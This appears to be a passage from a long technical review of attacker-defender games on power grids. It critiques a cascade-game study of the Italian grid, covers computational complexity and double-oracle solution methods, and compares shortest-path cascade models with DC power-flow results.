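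The gap may be real despite the high p-value. The paper gives few details of the test, but if it treated the results for different budgets as repeated measurements, the large differences between budgets would count as noise. In an invented example, the minimax defence loses 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 consumers at six budgets, and the load-based defence loses exactly 15.6 more each time. An ordinary analysis of variance on these twelve numbers gives a p-value of about 0.18, even though the gap never varies. Comparing the defences budget by budget would reveal the gap.

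It is also unclear what the p-value refers to. The cascade rule is deterministic, and the expected payoffs are calculated rather than estimated from repeated draws. If the calculations are accurate, a difference in payoffs for this grid and these budgets needs no significance test. A test would help judge whether the gap is likely to appear on other grids, but that requires results from many grids.

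### Extra attacks and extra defences

The experiment also compared how much extra resources helped each player. When both used their minimax strategies and the defender could harden one node, raising the attack budget from one node to six tripled the attacker's payoff. When the attacker could hit one node, raising the defence budget from one to six improved the defender's result by a factor of only 1.7, which appears to mean that the expected loss fell to about 59% of its original value. If L is the expected loss when each player has a budget of one node, five extra attacks add about 2L, while five extra hardened nodes subtract only about 0.4L.

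Matching the attacker's budget did not keep the loss constant either. The expected payoff rose with each increase when both players had equal budgets.

Shakarian and colleagues conclude that the game favours the attacker. They suspect this is because a hardened node can still fail in a cascade, so hardening does not fully protect it. This is plausible, but they did not run a version in which hardened nodes also withstand overload, and a similar imbalance can arise without cascades.

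Suppose 13 separate hubs each supply the same number of consumers, and nothing overloads. With one attack, hardening six hubs instead of one reduces the expected loss from 12/13 of a hub to 7/13, a factor of 1.7. With one hardened hub, making six attacks instead of one multiplies the expected loss by six. If both budgets rise together from one to six, the expected loss rises at every step, from 0.92 hubs to 3.23. The attacker benefits more because each extra attack adds a new target, while each extra hardened hub only slightly raises the chance that any given attack hits a protected hub.

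Extra attacks gave the attacker a threefold increase on the Italian grid, compared with a sixfold increase in this example. One likely reason is that an additional attack gains nothing from consumers that earlier attacks have already cut off.

Spare capacity had a more regular effect. On the undefended grid, the greedy attacker's payoff fell roughly linearly as the capacity margin rose. Shakarian and colleagues fitted a separate line for each attack budget from one to six, and each line explained at least 84% of the variation in payoff. In the two-feeder network, by contrast, the damage from losing a relay drops from four consumers to none in a single step at α = 1. A large grid has many such thresholds at different margins, which together may produce a nearly steady decline.

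The comparison of the two defences used only α = 0.5, so it does not show how spare capacity affects the gap between them. The toy networks suggest that more spare capacity could narrow or widen the gap. When α rises from 0.5 to 1, the load-based plan's extra loss falls from 0.8 consumers to 0.06 in the original two-feeder network, but rises from 2.47 to 3.6 in the version with source Q added.

### One grid and several maps of it

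The experiment used a map from Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues' *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (2008). Like the game paper, it reports 310 nodes and 361 lines, but it lists 97 sources, 113 consumers and 100 junctions. *Influence of the topology on the power flux* (2009), also by Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, gives the same counts for all three types. The game paper lists 113 sources and 96 consumers, so someone seems to have swapped the two labels.

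If the mistake is only in the description, 15.6 consumers are about 14% of the total instead of 16%. If it also affected the simulations, the model had the grid's consumers supplying its power stations, and the results describe a different network. The published figures don't show which happened.

Some of the source nodes in the 2008 map are artificial and represent power arriving from neighbouring countries. In the game, the attacker can destroy such a node and the defender can harden it, although it does not correspond to a single installation.

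Other researchers have modelled the Italian grid with quite different numbers of nodes and lines. The survey *The Power Grid as a Complex Network* (2011) describes one study with 127 substations and 171 lines at 380 kV, and another of the transmission grid with 521 nodes and 679 lines. Splitting one station into several nodes, or merging several into one, changes the shortest paths and what the defender can protect by hardening one node.

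It also changes the payoff, which counts every consumer node equally. The 2009 paper uses data from a working day in spring, when total demand was 31.8 gigawatts, or about 280 megawatts for each of the 113 consumer nodes on average. At that average, 15.6 nodes would draw about 4.4 gigawatts. The actual amount could be much higher or lower, depending on whether the extra nodes supplied large cities or small towns.

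### A test that would settle the gap

No one appears to have published a replication of the Italian experiment. The closest later work is by Cunningham and Tucker, whose neural network had a much smaller advantage over the menu of ranking and random choice on large networks than on small ones. They explain that the absolute differences shrink because each player still chooses only two nodes, which can affect a smaller share of a larger network. This suggests the 16% gap depends partly on the size of the budgets relative to the grid, but they did not test the load-based defence by itself.

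In *The Defense of Networked Targets in General Lotto games*, Aghajan, Paarporn and Marden (2023) compare fixed and randomised defences on many networks, but without cascades. Both players allocate resources to nodes, and the defender secures a link only by outcompeting the attacker at both ends. They computed fixed allocations on large random networks and concluded from the results that randomising is important.

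A similar comparison with cascades would need three defences: the load-based plan, the best fixed plan and the minimax mix. Each should face the attacker's best response to it, so that the results separate the loss caused by a poor ranking from the loss caused by being predictable. The test should also cover several capacity margins and many grids, with the difference between defences calculated separately for each grid.

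The single-attack version of this test would take little computation, because one cascade simulation per node is enough to find all three losses exactly. For the Italian map, that means 310 simulations at each capacity margin. With two attacks, the number rises to about 48,000, because the defender also needs to know the damage from attacking each pair of nodes.

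## Whether the best strategies can be computed

A computer can easily simulate every attack on one or two nodes of the Italian grid, but each additional node attacked multiplies the number of possible attacks by at least 50. The table shows how long one processor would take at an assumed speed of 1,000 cascades a second.

| Nodes attacked | Possible sets | Time to simulate them all |
|---|---|---|
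| 1 | 310 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 47,895 | 48 seconds |
| 3 | 4.9 million | 82 minutes |
| 4 | 377 million | 4.4 days |
| 5 | 23 billion | 267 days |
| 6 | 1.2 trillion | 37 years |

The defender's choices don't require extra simulations, because a cascade depends only on which attacked nodes are unprotected. If two of six attacked nodes are hardened, the cascade is the same as if only the other four had been attacked. A thousand processors could therefore simulate every cascade in about two weeks.

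Finding the minimax defence would still be difficult. If each player can choose six nodes, the linear program has more than a trillion variables, as many constraints and a table of about 10^24 payoffs.

### Which problems are hard

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP. NP-completeness therefore rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved.

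Shakarian and colleagues ask whether a player who knows the opponent's strategy can reach a given expected payoff by choosing a single set of nodes. The answer depends on what the opponent does.

| Opponent's strategy | Finding the attacker's best response | Finding the defender's best response |
|---|---|---|
| One known set, within the player's own budget | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| One known set, larger than the player's own budget | NP-complete | NP-complete |
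| A random choice of one node | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| A random choice among larger sets | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The best strategy is easy to compute in some cases. If the defender knows which nodes will be attacked and can harden them all, the loss is zero. If the attacker picks a single node at random, the defender multiplies each node's probability of attack by the damage its loss would cause, and hardens the nodes with the highest products. An attacker who can target only one node can find the best target by checking how much damage the loss of each node would cause.

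Finding the best defence against a known attack is NP-hard when the attack has more targets than the defender can harden. Shakarian and colleagues prove this using the set-cover problem, which asks whether some k sets from a given collection together contain every element. They turn the problem into a grid by drawing a source for each set, a consumer for each element, and a line between them wherever the set contains the element. The defender can harden k sources, and the attacker destroys the rest. Every consumer keeps its supply exactly when the sets for the hardened sources together contain every element. A fast method for finding the best defence would therefore also solve set cover, which is NP-complete.

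The row of five sources, A to E, is a small example. If the attacker destroys every unprotected source, hardening B and D keeps all four towns supplied, but hardening only one source would not.

When the attack is random, the problem can be hard even if the defender has a larger budget than the attacker. Suppose the attacker picks a consumer at random and destroys all its sources. To lose nothing, the defender must harden at least one source of every consumer, which is again a set cover problem. In the row of five sources, each such attack destroys only two nodes.

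The proof for the attacker uses the vertex-cover problem, which is to decide whether some k nodes of a network touch all of its lines. Every node is both a source and a consumer, no node can supply itself, and nothing is hardened. A surviving node keeps its supply as long as it has a surviving neighbour. To cut off every surviving node, the attacker has to destroy at least one end of every line, so the destroyed nodes form a vertex cover.

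None of these proofs relies on a cascade, because the capacity margin is large enough to prevent overloads. The difficulty comes from choosing a good combination of nodes, and it would remain in a grid with unlimited line capacity.

The proofs also assume that at least one budget can grow with the network. If neither player can ever choose more than six nodes, the number of sets grows only as the sixth power of the number of nodes, so checking everything takes polynomial time. The problem then counts as tractable in theory, but checking everything on the Italian grid would still take 37 years. NP-completeness therefore doesn't explain why the Italian experiment was difficult.

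### Fixed plans and random plans

It seems even harder to find the best fixed plan against an attacker who can see it. Gutowski and colleagues prove that in their controller game, which has no overloads, this problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems about deciding whether one player has a choice that works against every reply. Even checking a proposed defence means solving the attacker's problem, which is NP-complete in this game too. Most computer scientists expect Σ₂ᴾ to be larger than NP, but if P equals NP, then Σ₂ᴾ also equals P.

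The attacker's problem is easier on networks with low treewidth, meaning those that are close to being trees. Gutowski and colleagues give a fast algorithm for these networks. It works through the network piece by piece, so it would not apply directly to a cascade model in which one failure can overload a distant line.

Wang, Liu and Shroff (2017), in *Non-Additive Security Games*, point out that the 2014 proofs concern best responses and do not easily extend to mixed strategies, because a player might be able to find a minimax mixed strategy without solving every best-response problem. For a broad class of games with a fixed attack budget, they prove that a minimax mixed strategy can be found in polynomial time if and only if a related optimisation problem for the defender can be solved in polynomial time. Gutowski and colleagues leave open how hard it is to compute the value of their own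 game.

Computing the value of the 2014 game is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. To see why, suppose every consumer has a direct line to exactly two sources, the margin is α = 1, and the attacker can hit two nodes. To guarantee zero loss, the defender has to harden every consumer and at least one of its two sources. Randomising does not help, because the average loss is zero only if every plan in the mix has zero loss. In the row of five sources, the defender would need to harden 34 nodes: all 32 consumers plus B and D. On a general network of this kind, deciding whether a given budget is enough means solving vertex cover, an NP-hard problem.

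In the same paper, Wang, Liu and Shroff propose an approximation based on synergy. The synergy of two nodes is the damage from losing both minus the sum of the damage from losing each alone. The method ignores small synergies, which can split the game into parts that are easy to solve. If the attacker can hit two nodes and no ignored synergy is larger than ε, the error in the game's value is at most 8ε.

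In tests on random networks that measured damage by the size of the remaining connected groups, most synergies were close to zero. Cascades can produce much larger synergies. For the two relays in the two-feeder network, the synergy is −4 at α = 0.5 and +4 at α = 1, both equal in magnitude to the greatest possible loss.

### Why greedy choices have no general guarantee

Choosing nodes greedily, one at a time, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible payoff if two conditions hold. The payoff must never fall as the set of chosen nodes grows, and it must be submodular, which means that each node adds no more to a larger set than it would to a smaller one.

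*Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) studies a game in which the defender places monitors to detect a spreading infection before it reaches too many people. A new monitor helps only if the others would have missed the outbreak, so its benefit shrinks as the defender adds more. Tang uses the 63% guarantee for single placements to prove the same guarantee for a randomised defence.

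The cascade game has no such guarantee, because its payoff is neither submodular nor supermodular (the opposite property, in which each node adds more to a larger set). At α = 1 in the two-feeder network, losing one relay cuts off nobody, but losing both cuts off all four consumers, so the second relay adds more than the first. Destroying a consumer adds one to the payoff if nothing else is attacked, but adds nothing once the hub is gone. Shakarian and colleagues show that neither property holds for the defender either.

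A greedy attacker can do arbitrarily worse than an optimal one. With the hub hardened and two attacks at α = 1, the greedy attacker picks two consumers rather than both relays. If the hub fed 100 consumers instead of four, the greedy attacker would still cut off only two, although attacking both relays would cut off all 100.

Greedy defence can fail even when the best answer is obvious. Suppose α = 0.5 and the defender, who can harden two nodes, knows the attacker will target both relays. Hardening both relays prevents all damage, but hardening only one saves nobody because the remaining feeder then overloads. A greedy defender therefore has no reason to start with a relay.

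Adding a node to an attack can reduce the damage, so the payoff is not monotone. In the original two-feeder network at α = 0.5, attacking a consumer as well as r1 reduced the loss from four consumers to one. Hardening that consumer raised the loss again.

Shakarian and colleagues prove that the payoff is monotone for one player exactly when it is monotone for the other. They cite this result to argue that every node the greedy method adds improves the player's payoff. But the result doesn't establish that either payoff is monotone, and the example shows that neither is in general. A greedy method can still reject harmful additions by comparing the payoff before and after each one. Because adding a node can lower the payoff, an exhaustive search also has to include attacks that use less than the full budget.

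Monotonicity depends on the cascade rule. Under the threshold rule, adding targets to an attack never reduces the number of failures, because each additional failure can only push its neighbours closer to their thresholds.

### The double-oracle algorithm

The double-oracle algorithm, which Shakarian and colleagues use for the minimax strategies, avoids writing out the whole game. Like the decomposition method for fixed plans, it builds its lists of choices gradually. Each player starts with a short list of sets. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

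1. Solve the small game in which both players choose only from their lists.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mix, searching all possible sets.
3. Add these responses to the lists, and stop if neither is new.

The table shows it applied to the three-hub game, in which A, B and C supply 10, 6 and 4 consumers. Both lists start with only A.

| Round | Defender's list | Attacker's list | Value of the small game | New response |
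|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | Attacker adds B |
| 2 | A | A, B | 6 | Defender adds B |
| 3 | A, B | A, B | 3.75 | Attacker adds C |
| 4 | A, B | A, B, C | 4 | Defender adds C |
| 5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 3.87 | None |

In this example, the algorithm lists every choice. If C supplied only 3 consumers, the algorithm would stop after round 3, because attacking C would then gain less than the 3.75 from attacking A or B. On a large network, it can save a great deal of work by never listing most of the possible sets.

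In every round, exact best responses also bound the value of the full game. The attacker's best response to the current defence gives the upper bound, and the defender's best response to the current attack gives the lower bound. In round 3, for example, the value is between 3.75 and 4. A defender who runs out of time can use the current defence, knowing that the expected loss will be at most the upper bound.

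With exact responses, the algorithm eventually finds the minimax strategies, because each round adds at least one new set and there are finitely many sets, but it may take a very long time. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pick a number. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one.

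Both players should pick the highest number available, but the algorithm moves up only one number at a time because the best response to a number is the next one up. With a million numbers and a random start, it needs hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice the algorithm often reaches strong play in tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games.

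An exact solution can also require a very large number of node sets. Gutowski and colleagues consider a network in which every node is joined to every other, and each player chooses half the nodes. The attacker disables everything only by choosing exactly the nodes that hold the controllers. With 20 nodes, the minimax defence must use all 184,756 possible sets of ten.

A defender who can accept a small error may need far fewer sets than the exact solution requires. In this network, if the defender chooses at random among only 100 of those sets, the attacker has at most a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly. On average, at least 9.9 nodes survive, compared with just under 10 for the exact solution.

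### What greedy responses cost

The Italian experiment used greedy responses because computing exact ones would have taken too long. A greedy player with a budget of six examines 1,845 candidates instead of 1.2 trillion sets. The player must score each candidate against every set in the opponent's mix, so rounds become slower as the lists of sets grow.

Shakarian and colleagues found that run time rose roughly in proportion to the budget. The longest run took 12 days, and they expected that larger budgets or networks would in general take too long to run. They wrote the program in Python and used a single processor core, so a faster implementation could reduce the run time considerably.

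If the algorithm finds responses greedily, it may stop before it reaches the minimax strategies. For example, if it never tests an attack on both relays, the final defence may leave both unprotected, and the calculated upper limit on the loss will be too low. To make that limit reliable, the attacker's responses have to be exact. A greedy search for new defences may produce a worse mix, but an exact search for attacks will still show how much the defender can lose with it.

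### Learning to predict cascades

Cunningham and Tucker train a neural network to predict cascade outcomes and use the predictions to choose strategies. In their games, each player chooses two nodes. In a 1,000-node network, each player has 499,500 possible pairs, so the payoff table has about 250 billion entries.

The training examples come from small sub-games, and there are three times as many sub-games as nodes in the network. In each sub-game, both players may choose only from the same five nodes, which gives ten pairs per player and 100 combinations to simulate. The rest of the network still takes part in the cascade. The neural network represents each pair jointly, because the damage from losing two nodes together may differ from what their separate effects would suggest.

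They then create extra examples, which they call counterfactual data, by combining attacked nodes from different simulations. Suppose one simulation shows which nodes fail after an attack on node v, and another shows which fail after an attack on node w. If the two groups of failures together would not make any other node fail, their union is a valid outcome for an attack on both v and w. On a network of 100 nodes under the threshold rule, checking this takes about half as long as running a new simulation.

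Under the overload rule, the check uses a cautious estimate of how much load could shift to each surviving node, so it may reject valid combinations. For 1,000 nodes, Cunningham and Tucker started with about 319,000 simulated examples and added 3.8 million counterfactual ones under the threshold rule, or just under 3 million under the overload rule.

On 25 nodes, the results could be compared with the exact equilibrium. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The menu is the mixture of random choice and ranked nodes described earlier.

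| Method | Difference, threshold rule | Difference, overload rule | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0 | 0 | 8–10 |
| Menu | 3.51 | 5.41 | 0.2 |
| Neural network, random examples | 5.34 | 7.18 | 10–20 |
| With sub-games | 1.68 | 0.00007 | 18–21 |
| With sub-games and counterfactual data | 1.85 | 0.0145 | 42–47 |

Training on sub-games helped much more than adding counterfactual data, which slightly increased the divergence from the equilibrium under both rules. The full method came close to the equilibrium under the overload rule but not under the threshold rule, and it took several times longer than solving the game exactly. Cunningham and Tucker describe the divergence as a noisy measure. A game can also have several equilibria, so a strategy may be far from the equilibrium they calculated and still be hard to exploit.

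Exploitability, which here means the combined gain of both players, is a more direct test. The next table converts it from a share of the network to a number of nodes.

| Network size | Menu | Neural network, random examples | With sub-games | With sub-games and counterfactual data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |

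On 1,000 nodes, the neural network beats the menu only with the counterfactual data. These figures may be too low, because Cunningham and Tucker estimated the best responses by training opponents, which could have missed better responses. This seems most likely on the largest network, where the opponent chooses from almost half a million pairs.

The 100-node game may not need a neural network. Its payoff table has 24.5 million entries, but each outcome depends only on which attacked nodes are unprotected, so there are only 5,051 cases to simulate (4,950 pairs, 100 single nodes and no node at all). At about 4 milliseconds per simulation, the speed reported for the threshold rule, a computer could simulate them all in about 20 seconds. The double-oracle algorithm could then look up exact responses. For 1,000 nodes, the number of cases rises to about 500,000, so predicting some of them instead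 of simulating them could save more time.

### Newer methods

Research in 2025 and 2026 has improved several parts of the double-oracle approach, but the methods below were developed for other security games, and their papers include no tests on cascading failures.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) reduces the number of payoffs that need simulation by predicting most of them. The method simulates payoffs that are uncertain and likely to affect the equilibrium, plus some chosen at random in case the predictions are wrong in unexpected places.

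A wrong prediction provably does no harm if it concerns a pair of choices that neither player could reach from equilibrium by changing strategy alone. If both players have 21 choices and use two of them in equilibrium, only 80 of the 441 payoffs matter. If they use 12 each, 360 matter, and far fewer can be ignored.

Their experiments on games of this size show the same pattern. In the game whose equilibrium uses two choices per player, the method needed only a third of the simulations required to measure every payoff, with no significant loss of quality. In the game whose equilibrium uses 12, measuring every payoff gave a clearly better result. The guarantee covers only choices already on the players' lists, so finding dangerous new attacks remains a separate problem. Storing past results may be enough for the simple 2014 cascade rule, but running fewer simulations could be valuable when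 each one models the physics of a grid in detail.

Two other papers focus on finding new responses in computer networks. *CyGym* (2025) uses a learned scoring function to search through combinations of devices. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) speeds up this search by narrowing the defender's options. Both use approximate responses, so, like the greedy method, they lose the guarantee that comes with exact ones.

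*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exact responses and instead improves the starting lists. The method learns from solved games which choices are likely to be useful in a similar new game. It accepts a solution only if the upper and lower limits on the value are close enough, so a poor starting list can slow it down but cannot make it accept a bad solution.

The largest tests use inspection games in which each player chooses three of 40 targets, giving 9,880 possible choices. With at most three rounds of additions, CAP-DO reached the required accuracy in 90.7% of games, compared with 52.7% for a hand-designed starting list. With up to ten rounds, it succeeded in every game. The method could suit a grid operator who must solve the game again whenever demand changes, but for a single game the training may take more time than it saves.

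With three-node attacks on the Italian grid, each player would have about 500 times as many choices as in these tests. Simulating the cascades would take only 82 minutes at the speed assumed earlier, and the algorithm could reuse the stored results in every round. Exact minimax defences against these attacks may therefore be computable if the algorithm needs only a moderate number of rounds.

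## Whether the cascade model points to the right nodes

Every defence discussed so far, fixed or random, depends on accurate damage figures. In the 2014 game, these figures come from a cascade rule that sends power along shortest paths. Power engineers object to this rule because electricity divides among all the available routes according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws. Even an exact solution to a path-based game may therefore protect the wrong nodes.

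### How electricity divides among routes

Engineers often calculate the flows with a simplified method called linearised, or "DC", power flow. Grids carry alternating current, but the simplified equations resemble those for a direct-current circuit. Each node i has a voltage angle θ_i, which describes how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the others. Power flows from higher angles to lower ones:

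flow(ij) = (θ_i − θ_j) / X_ij.

X_ij is the line's reactance, which measures how strongly the line opposes alternating current. At every node, the power flowing in plus the power generated must equal the power flowing out plus the power consumed. Together, these conditions determine the flow on every line.

Suppose a source, S, supplies a hub with five consumers, each drawing one unit. A short route of two lines runs from S to the hub through relay a, and a long route of three lines runs through relays b and c. Every line has a reactance of 1. If the angle at S is 6 higher than at the hub, the angle drops by 3 along each line of the short route and by 2 along each line of the long one. The short route therefore carries 3 units and the long route 2, which meets the total demand of 5. Under the shortest-path rule, the short route would carry all 5.

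If an attacker destroys a, all 5 units move to the long route, although neither b nor c is next to a. The table shows how many consumers the relevant model predicts will be cut off if each line can carry (1 + α) times its normal flow.

| Relay destroyed | Shortest paths, any α | DC flow, α = 0.5 | DC flow, α = 1 | DC flow, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| b or c | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

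The path-based model can underestimate or overestimate the damage from an attack. At α = 0.5 it treats the loss of b or c as harmless, although either loss overloads the short route. At α = 1.5 it predicts a blackout that would not happen, because it gives the long route no capacity.

The choice of model also affects whether randomising seems worthwhile. Suppose S and the hub are already hardened, α is 0.5, and the defender can harden one more node. In the path-based model, always hardening a limits the loss to one consumer, and randomising would hardly improve on that. With DC flow, the attacker can respond by destroying b, which cuts off all five consumers. Any fixed choice allows a loss of five, but hardening a, b or c with probability 1/3 each reduces the expected loss to 3.33.

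### A comparison on the eastern US grid

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared a power-flow cascade with two measures that need only a map of the network. They used 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard 300-node test grid. They removed up to ten nodes from each network, either at random or by choosing those with the most neighbours, the highest betweenness, the most traffic or the least traffic. Traffic is the power a node handles, calculated from DC flow.

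They measured the damage by the average path length between nodes, by connectivity loss (the average share of generators that a node could no longer reach), and by blackout size (the demand left unserved after a simulated cascade). The simulation recalculated the DC flow after each failure and disconnected overloaded lines, sooner if the overload was greater. When the grid split into parts, generators adjusted their output by up to 10%. If this was not enough, the simulation shut down generators or disconnected consumers until supply matched demand.

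Removing the ten nodes with the most traffic caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten with the least traffic.

Which attack looked worst depended on the measure. The attack on nodes with high betweenness was worst by path length, the attack on nodes with many neighbours was worst by connectivity loss, and the attack on high-traffic nodes was worst by blackout size. Across all simulations of the 40 areas, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. For attacks based on betweenness, the correlation was only 0.138. Many attacks with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts.

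These results do not directly test the 2014 game, because neither map-based measure includes a cascade. The weak correlation may reflect the lack of a cascade as much as the lack of electrical physics. Connectivity loss also differs from the 2014 payoff, because it counts a consumer that can no longer reach half the generators as half lost, whereas in the game that consumer still has a source.

### Why another model pointed to lightly loaded nodes

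The low figure for low-traffic nodes contradicts Wang and Rong, who had found that attacks on the least loaded nodes of the US grid could be the most harmful. Their "load" is not a flow of power. They calculate it from the number of neighbours k:

L_j = (k_j × Σ k_m)^a,

where m runs over the neighbours of node j and a is an adjustable parameter. Attacks on low-load nodes did more harm when a was below 0.7, and the two kinds of attack were about equally harmful at 0.7. *The Power Grid as a Complex Network* explains that a node under attack passes its load to its neighbours in this model, and that high-load nodes become the more dangerous ones when initial loads are larger.

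The sharing rule probably explains the result. If a is close to zero, every node has a load of about 1. A hub with ten neighbours then passes only about 0.1 to each, well within their 50% spare capacity. A node with a single neighbour passes its whole load to that neighbour, which fails. In a real grid, however, losing a consumer at the end of a line would reduce the flow through its neighbour, which would have less demand to supply.

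The disagreement had practical consequences. *Bringing down the electric grid*, a University of Vermont news article (Brown, 2010), reports that a military analyst described the Wang and Rong study to the US Congress in March 2010. In the article, Hines calls walls around the substations with the least flow "a massive waste of resources".

Simple models also disagree with each other. Unlike Wang and Rong, Motter and Lai found that the highly loaded nodes were the dangerous ones. On the western US grid, neither random attacks nor attacks on nodes with many neighbours started large cascades. A defender who relied only on simple models would have to choose between opposite recommendations about which nodes to protect.

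### What this means for the defender

The physical results weaken the case for solving a path-based game, because a minimax mixed strategy is optimal only for the payoffs used to compute it. But they support a much simpler defence, which is to protect substations with high traffic, many neighbours or high betweenness. Hines and colleagues conclude that this is likely to be cost-effective.

This does not fully support the load-based defence in the 2014 game, because load there counts shortest paths instead of power. In the five-consumer example, b and c have a nodal load of zero, although two-fifths of the power passes through them. A defender who has power-flow data should instead rank nodes by how much power passes through them.

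The 72% figure also comes from a ready-made attack list, and an attacker free to choose any ten nodes might do more damage. Averages also hide exceptions. Hines says in Brown's article that removing the substation with the most flow sometimes caused only a small blackout. Lightly loaded but damaging nodes also appear in the power-flow game of Wu and colleagues, so those in the Italian data could be real and not just a product of the shortest-path rule. Running the same attacks with DC flow and actual line capacities would help settle this.

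### What simple models get right

Shakarian and colleagues knew of earlier attack and defence models based on DC power flow, but argued that DC flow is not designed for rapid cascades such as the 2003 blackout in the eastern United States. DC flow does describe a steady state and leaves out fast changes in voltage and frequency. But the shortest-path rule also leaves out these changes, so their absence from DC flow is not a reason to prefer the shortest-path rule.

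A better argument for simple models is that they need little data and can show general trends. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) runs a neighbour-to-neighbour threshold model and a DC power-flow cascade on the same networks. In both, scale-free networks are the most robust, and the Polish power grid and a regular lattice are the most vulnerable, although the grid and the lattice look much worse in the power-flow model.

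Agreement can be closer for single attacks. Ouyang (2013) compared a purely topological model, a betweenness-based model and a DC flow model on the 300-node test grid, with line capacities proportional to a tolerance parameter. When one node failed and the tolerance was above 1.36 (equivalent to α = 0.36), any two of the three models gave more than 85% of the nodes the same flow-based score. The Italian experiment was above this threshold, with α = 0.5.

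This is encouraging for the single-attack game, but up to 44 of the 300 nodes could still have different scores. A defender needs correct scores for the few most damaging nodes, so agreement about many harmless ones helps little. Agreement at high tolerance is also partly automatic. *Don't go chasing artificial waterfalls* (2019) notes that a model without overloads is equivalent to one with unlimited capacity, so the cascade rule matters less as spare capacity grows.

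The path-based model did worse in a later test of deliberate attacks. Ouyang, Zhao and colleagues (2014), in *Comparisons of complex network based models and direct current power flow model*, found that a topological model with no cascades matched the flow-based results of the DC model once attack intensity passed 0.147. The path-based model, which uses betweenness, matched them only above 0.73, so adding the wrong cascade can give a worse estimate than ignoring cascades. If attack intensity is the share of nodes attacked, these thresholds correspond to about 44 and 219 nodes on the 300-node grid, compared with at most six in the Italian experiment.

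Counting the consumers that have lost every source seems easier to defend. LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*, removed nodes and lines in random order from a 24-node test grid and compared nine measures of damage with the results of AC power flow, the full nonlinear calculation, which includes voltage. They did not model cascades. One of the three best measures was the total demand at nodes with no remaining connection to a source, which is the 2014 payoff with each consumer weighted by its demand. It did much better than connectivity loss but nearly always underestimated the damage.

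Even the better measures were less reliable for individual failures than for averages, and the DC model also made errors. Errors on individual failures matter more in a game than in a study of random faults, because an attacker chooses which nodes to attack and will look for cases where the defender's model underestimates the damage.

### Combining simple models with physics

*Extended Topological Metrics for the Analysis of Power Grid Vulnerability* adds electrical distance, the distribution of power transfers and line limits to betweenness. On the Italian grid, this extended score identified critical components better than ordinary betweenness. This suggests that the extended score could improve the load-based defence without the need to solve a larger game.

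But electrical weights alone may not be enough. In *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization*, Tiwari, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) ranked line failures on a 39-node test grid by how much each one changed three centrality scores, all weighted by reactance. They then compared these rankings with the stress that each failure puts on the remaining lines. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the centrality and stress rankings are in the same order.

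| Ranking | Rank correlation with stress on the remaining lines |
|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.20 |
| Current-flow betweenness | 0.22 |
| Betweenness | 0.32 |
| DC flow on each line before the failure | 0.81 |

Ranking the lines by the power they normally carry worked far better than any of the centrality scores, which fits the high-traffic result from the eastern US grid. DC and full AC flow calculations ranked single failures by stress in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. For pairs of lines the correlation fell to 0.83, so the DC simplification is less accurate when the attacker can combine targets. Tiwari and colleagues recommend using the network scores only to narrow the search before a more detailed study. However, they measure stress after a failure, not the size of the blackout that might follow.

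A physical simulation can also supply the rules for a simpler model. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015), in *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, simulated many cascades and recorded which line failures tended to follow which. They used these records to build a network in which a link means that one line's failure makes another's more likely. Two lines hundreds of kilometres apart can be neighbours in this network.

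The influence graph method was tested on a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. Of about 4.2 million possible pairs of initial failures, only 3,170 caused any further failure. The influence graph produced cascades whose sizes had almost the same distribution as those in the physical simulation. Such a graph could be a fast cascade rule for the game. But an attacker exploits particular combinations of failures, so the defender would first need to check that the graph also predicts which attacks are dangerous.

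Physical simulation no longer takes very much computing time. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026) uses 30,000 cascades for each of two test grids and recalculates DC flow after every failure. The Italian map has about 48,000 possible pairs of nodes, which is the same order of magnitude. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to use shortest paths for attacks on one or two nodes. Getting the line data is probably harder than running the simulations.

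### What real outages show

Real blackouts can spread to places far from the first failure. Hines, Dobson and Rezaei trace the sequence of failures in the western US blackout of July 1996, which jumped hundreds of kilometres several times. This is strong evidence against models in which failures spread only to neighbours, but weaker evidence against the 2014 rule. That rule can also overload distant lines, though not necessarily the ones that would overload in a real grid.

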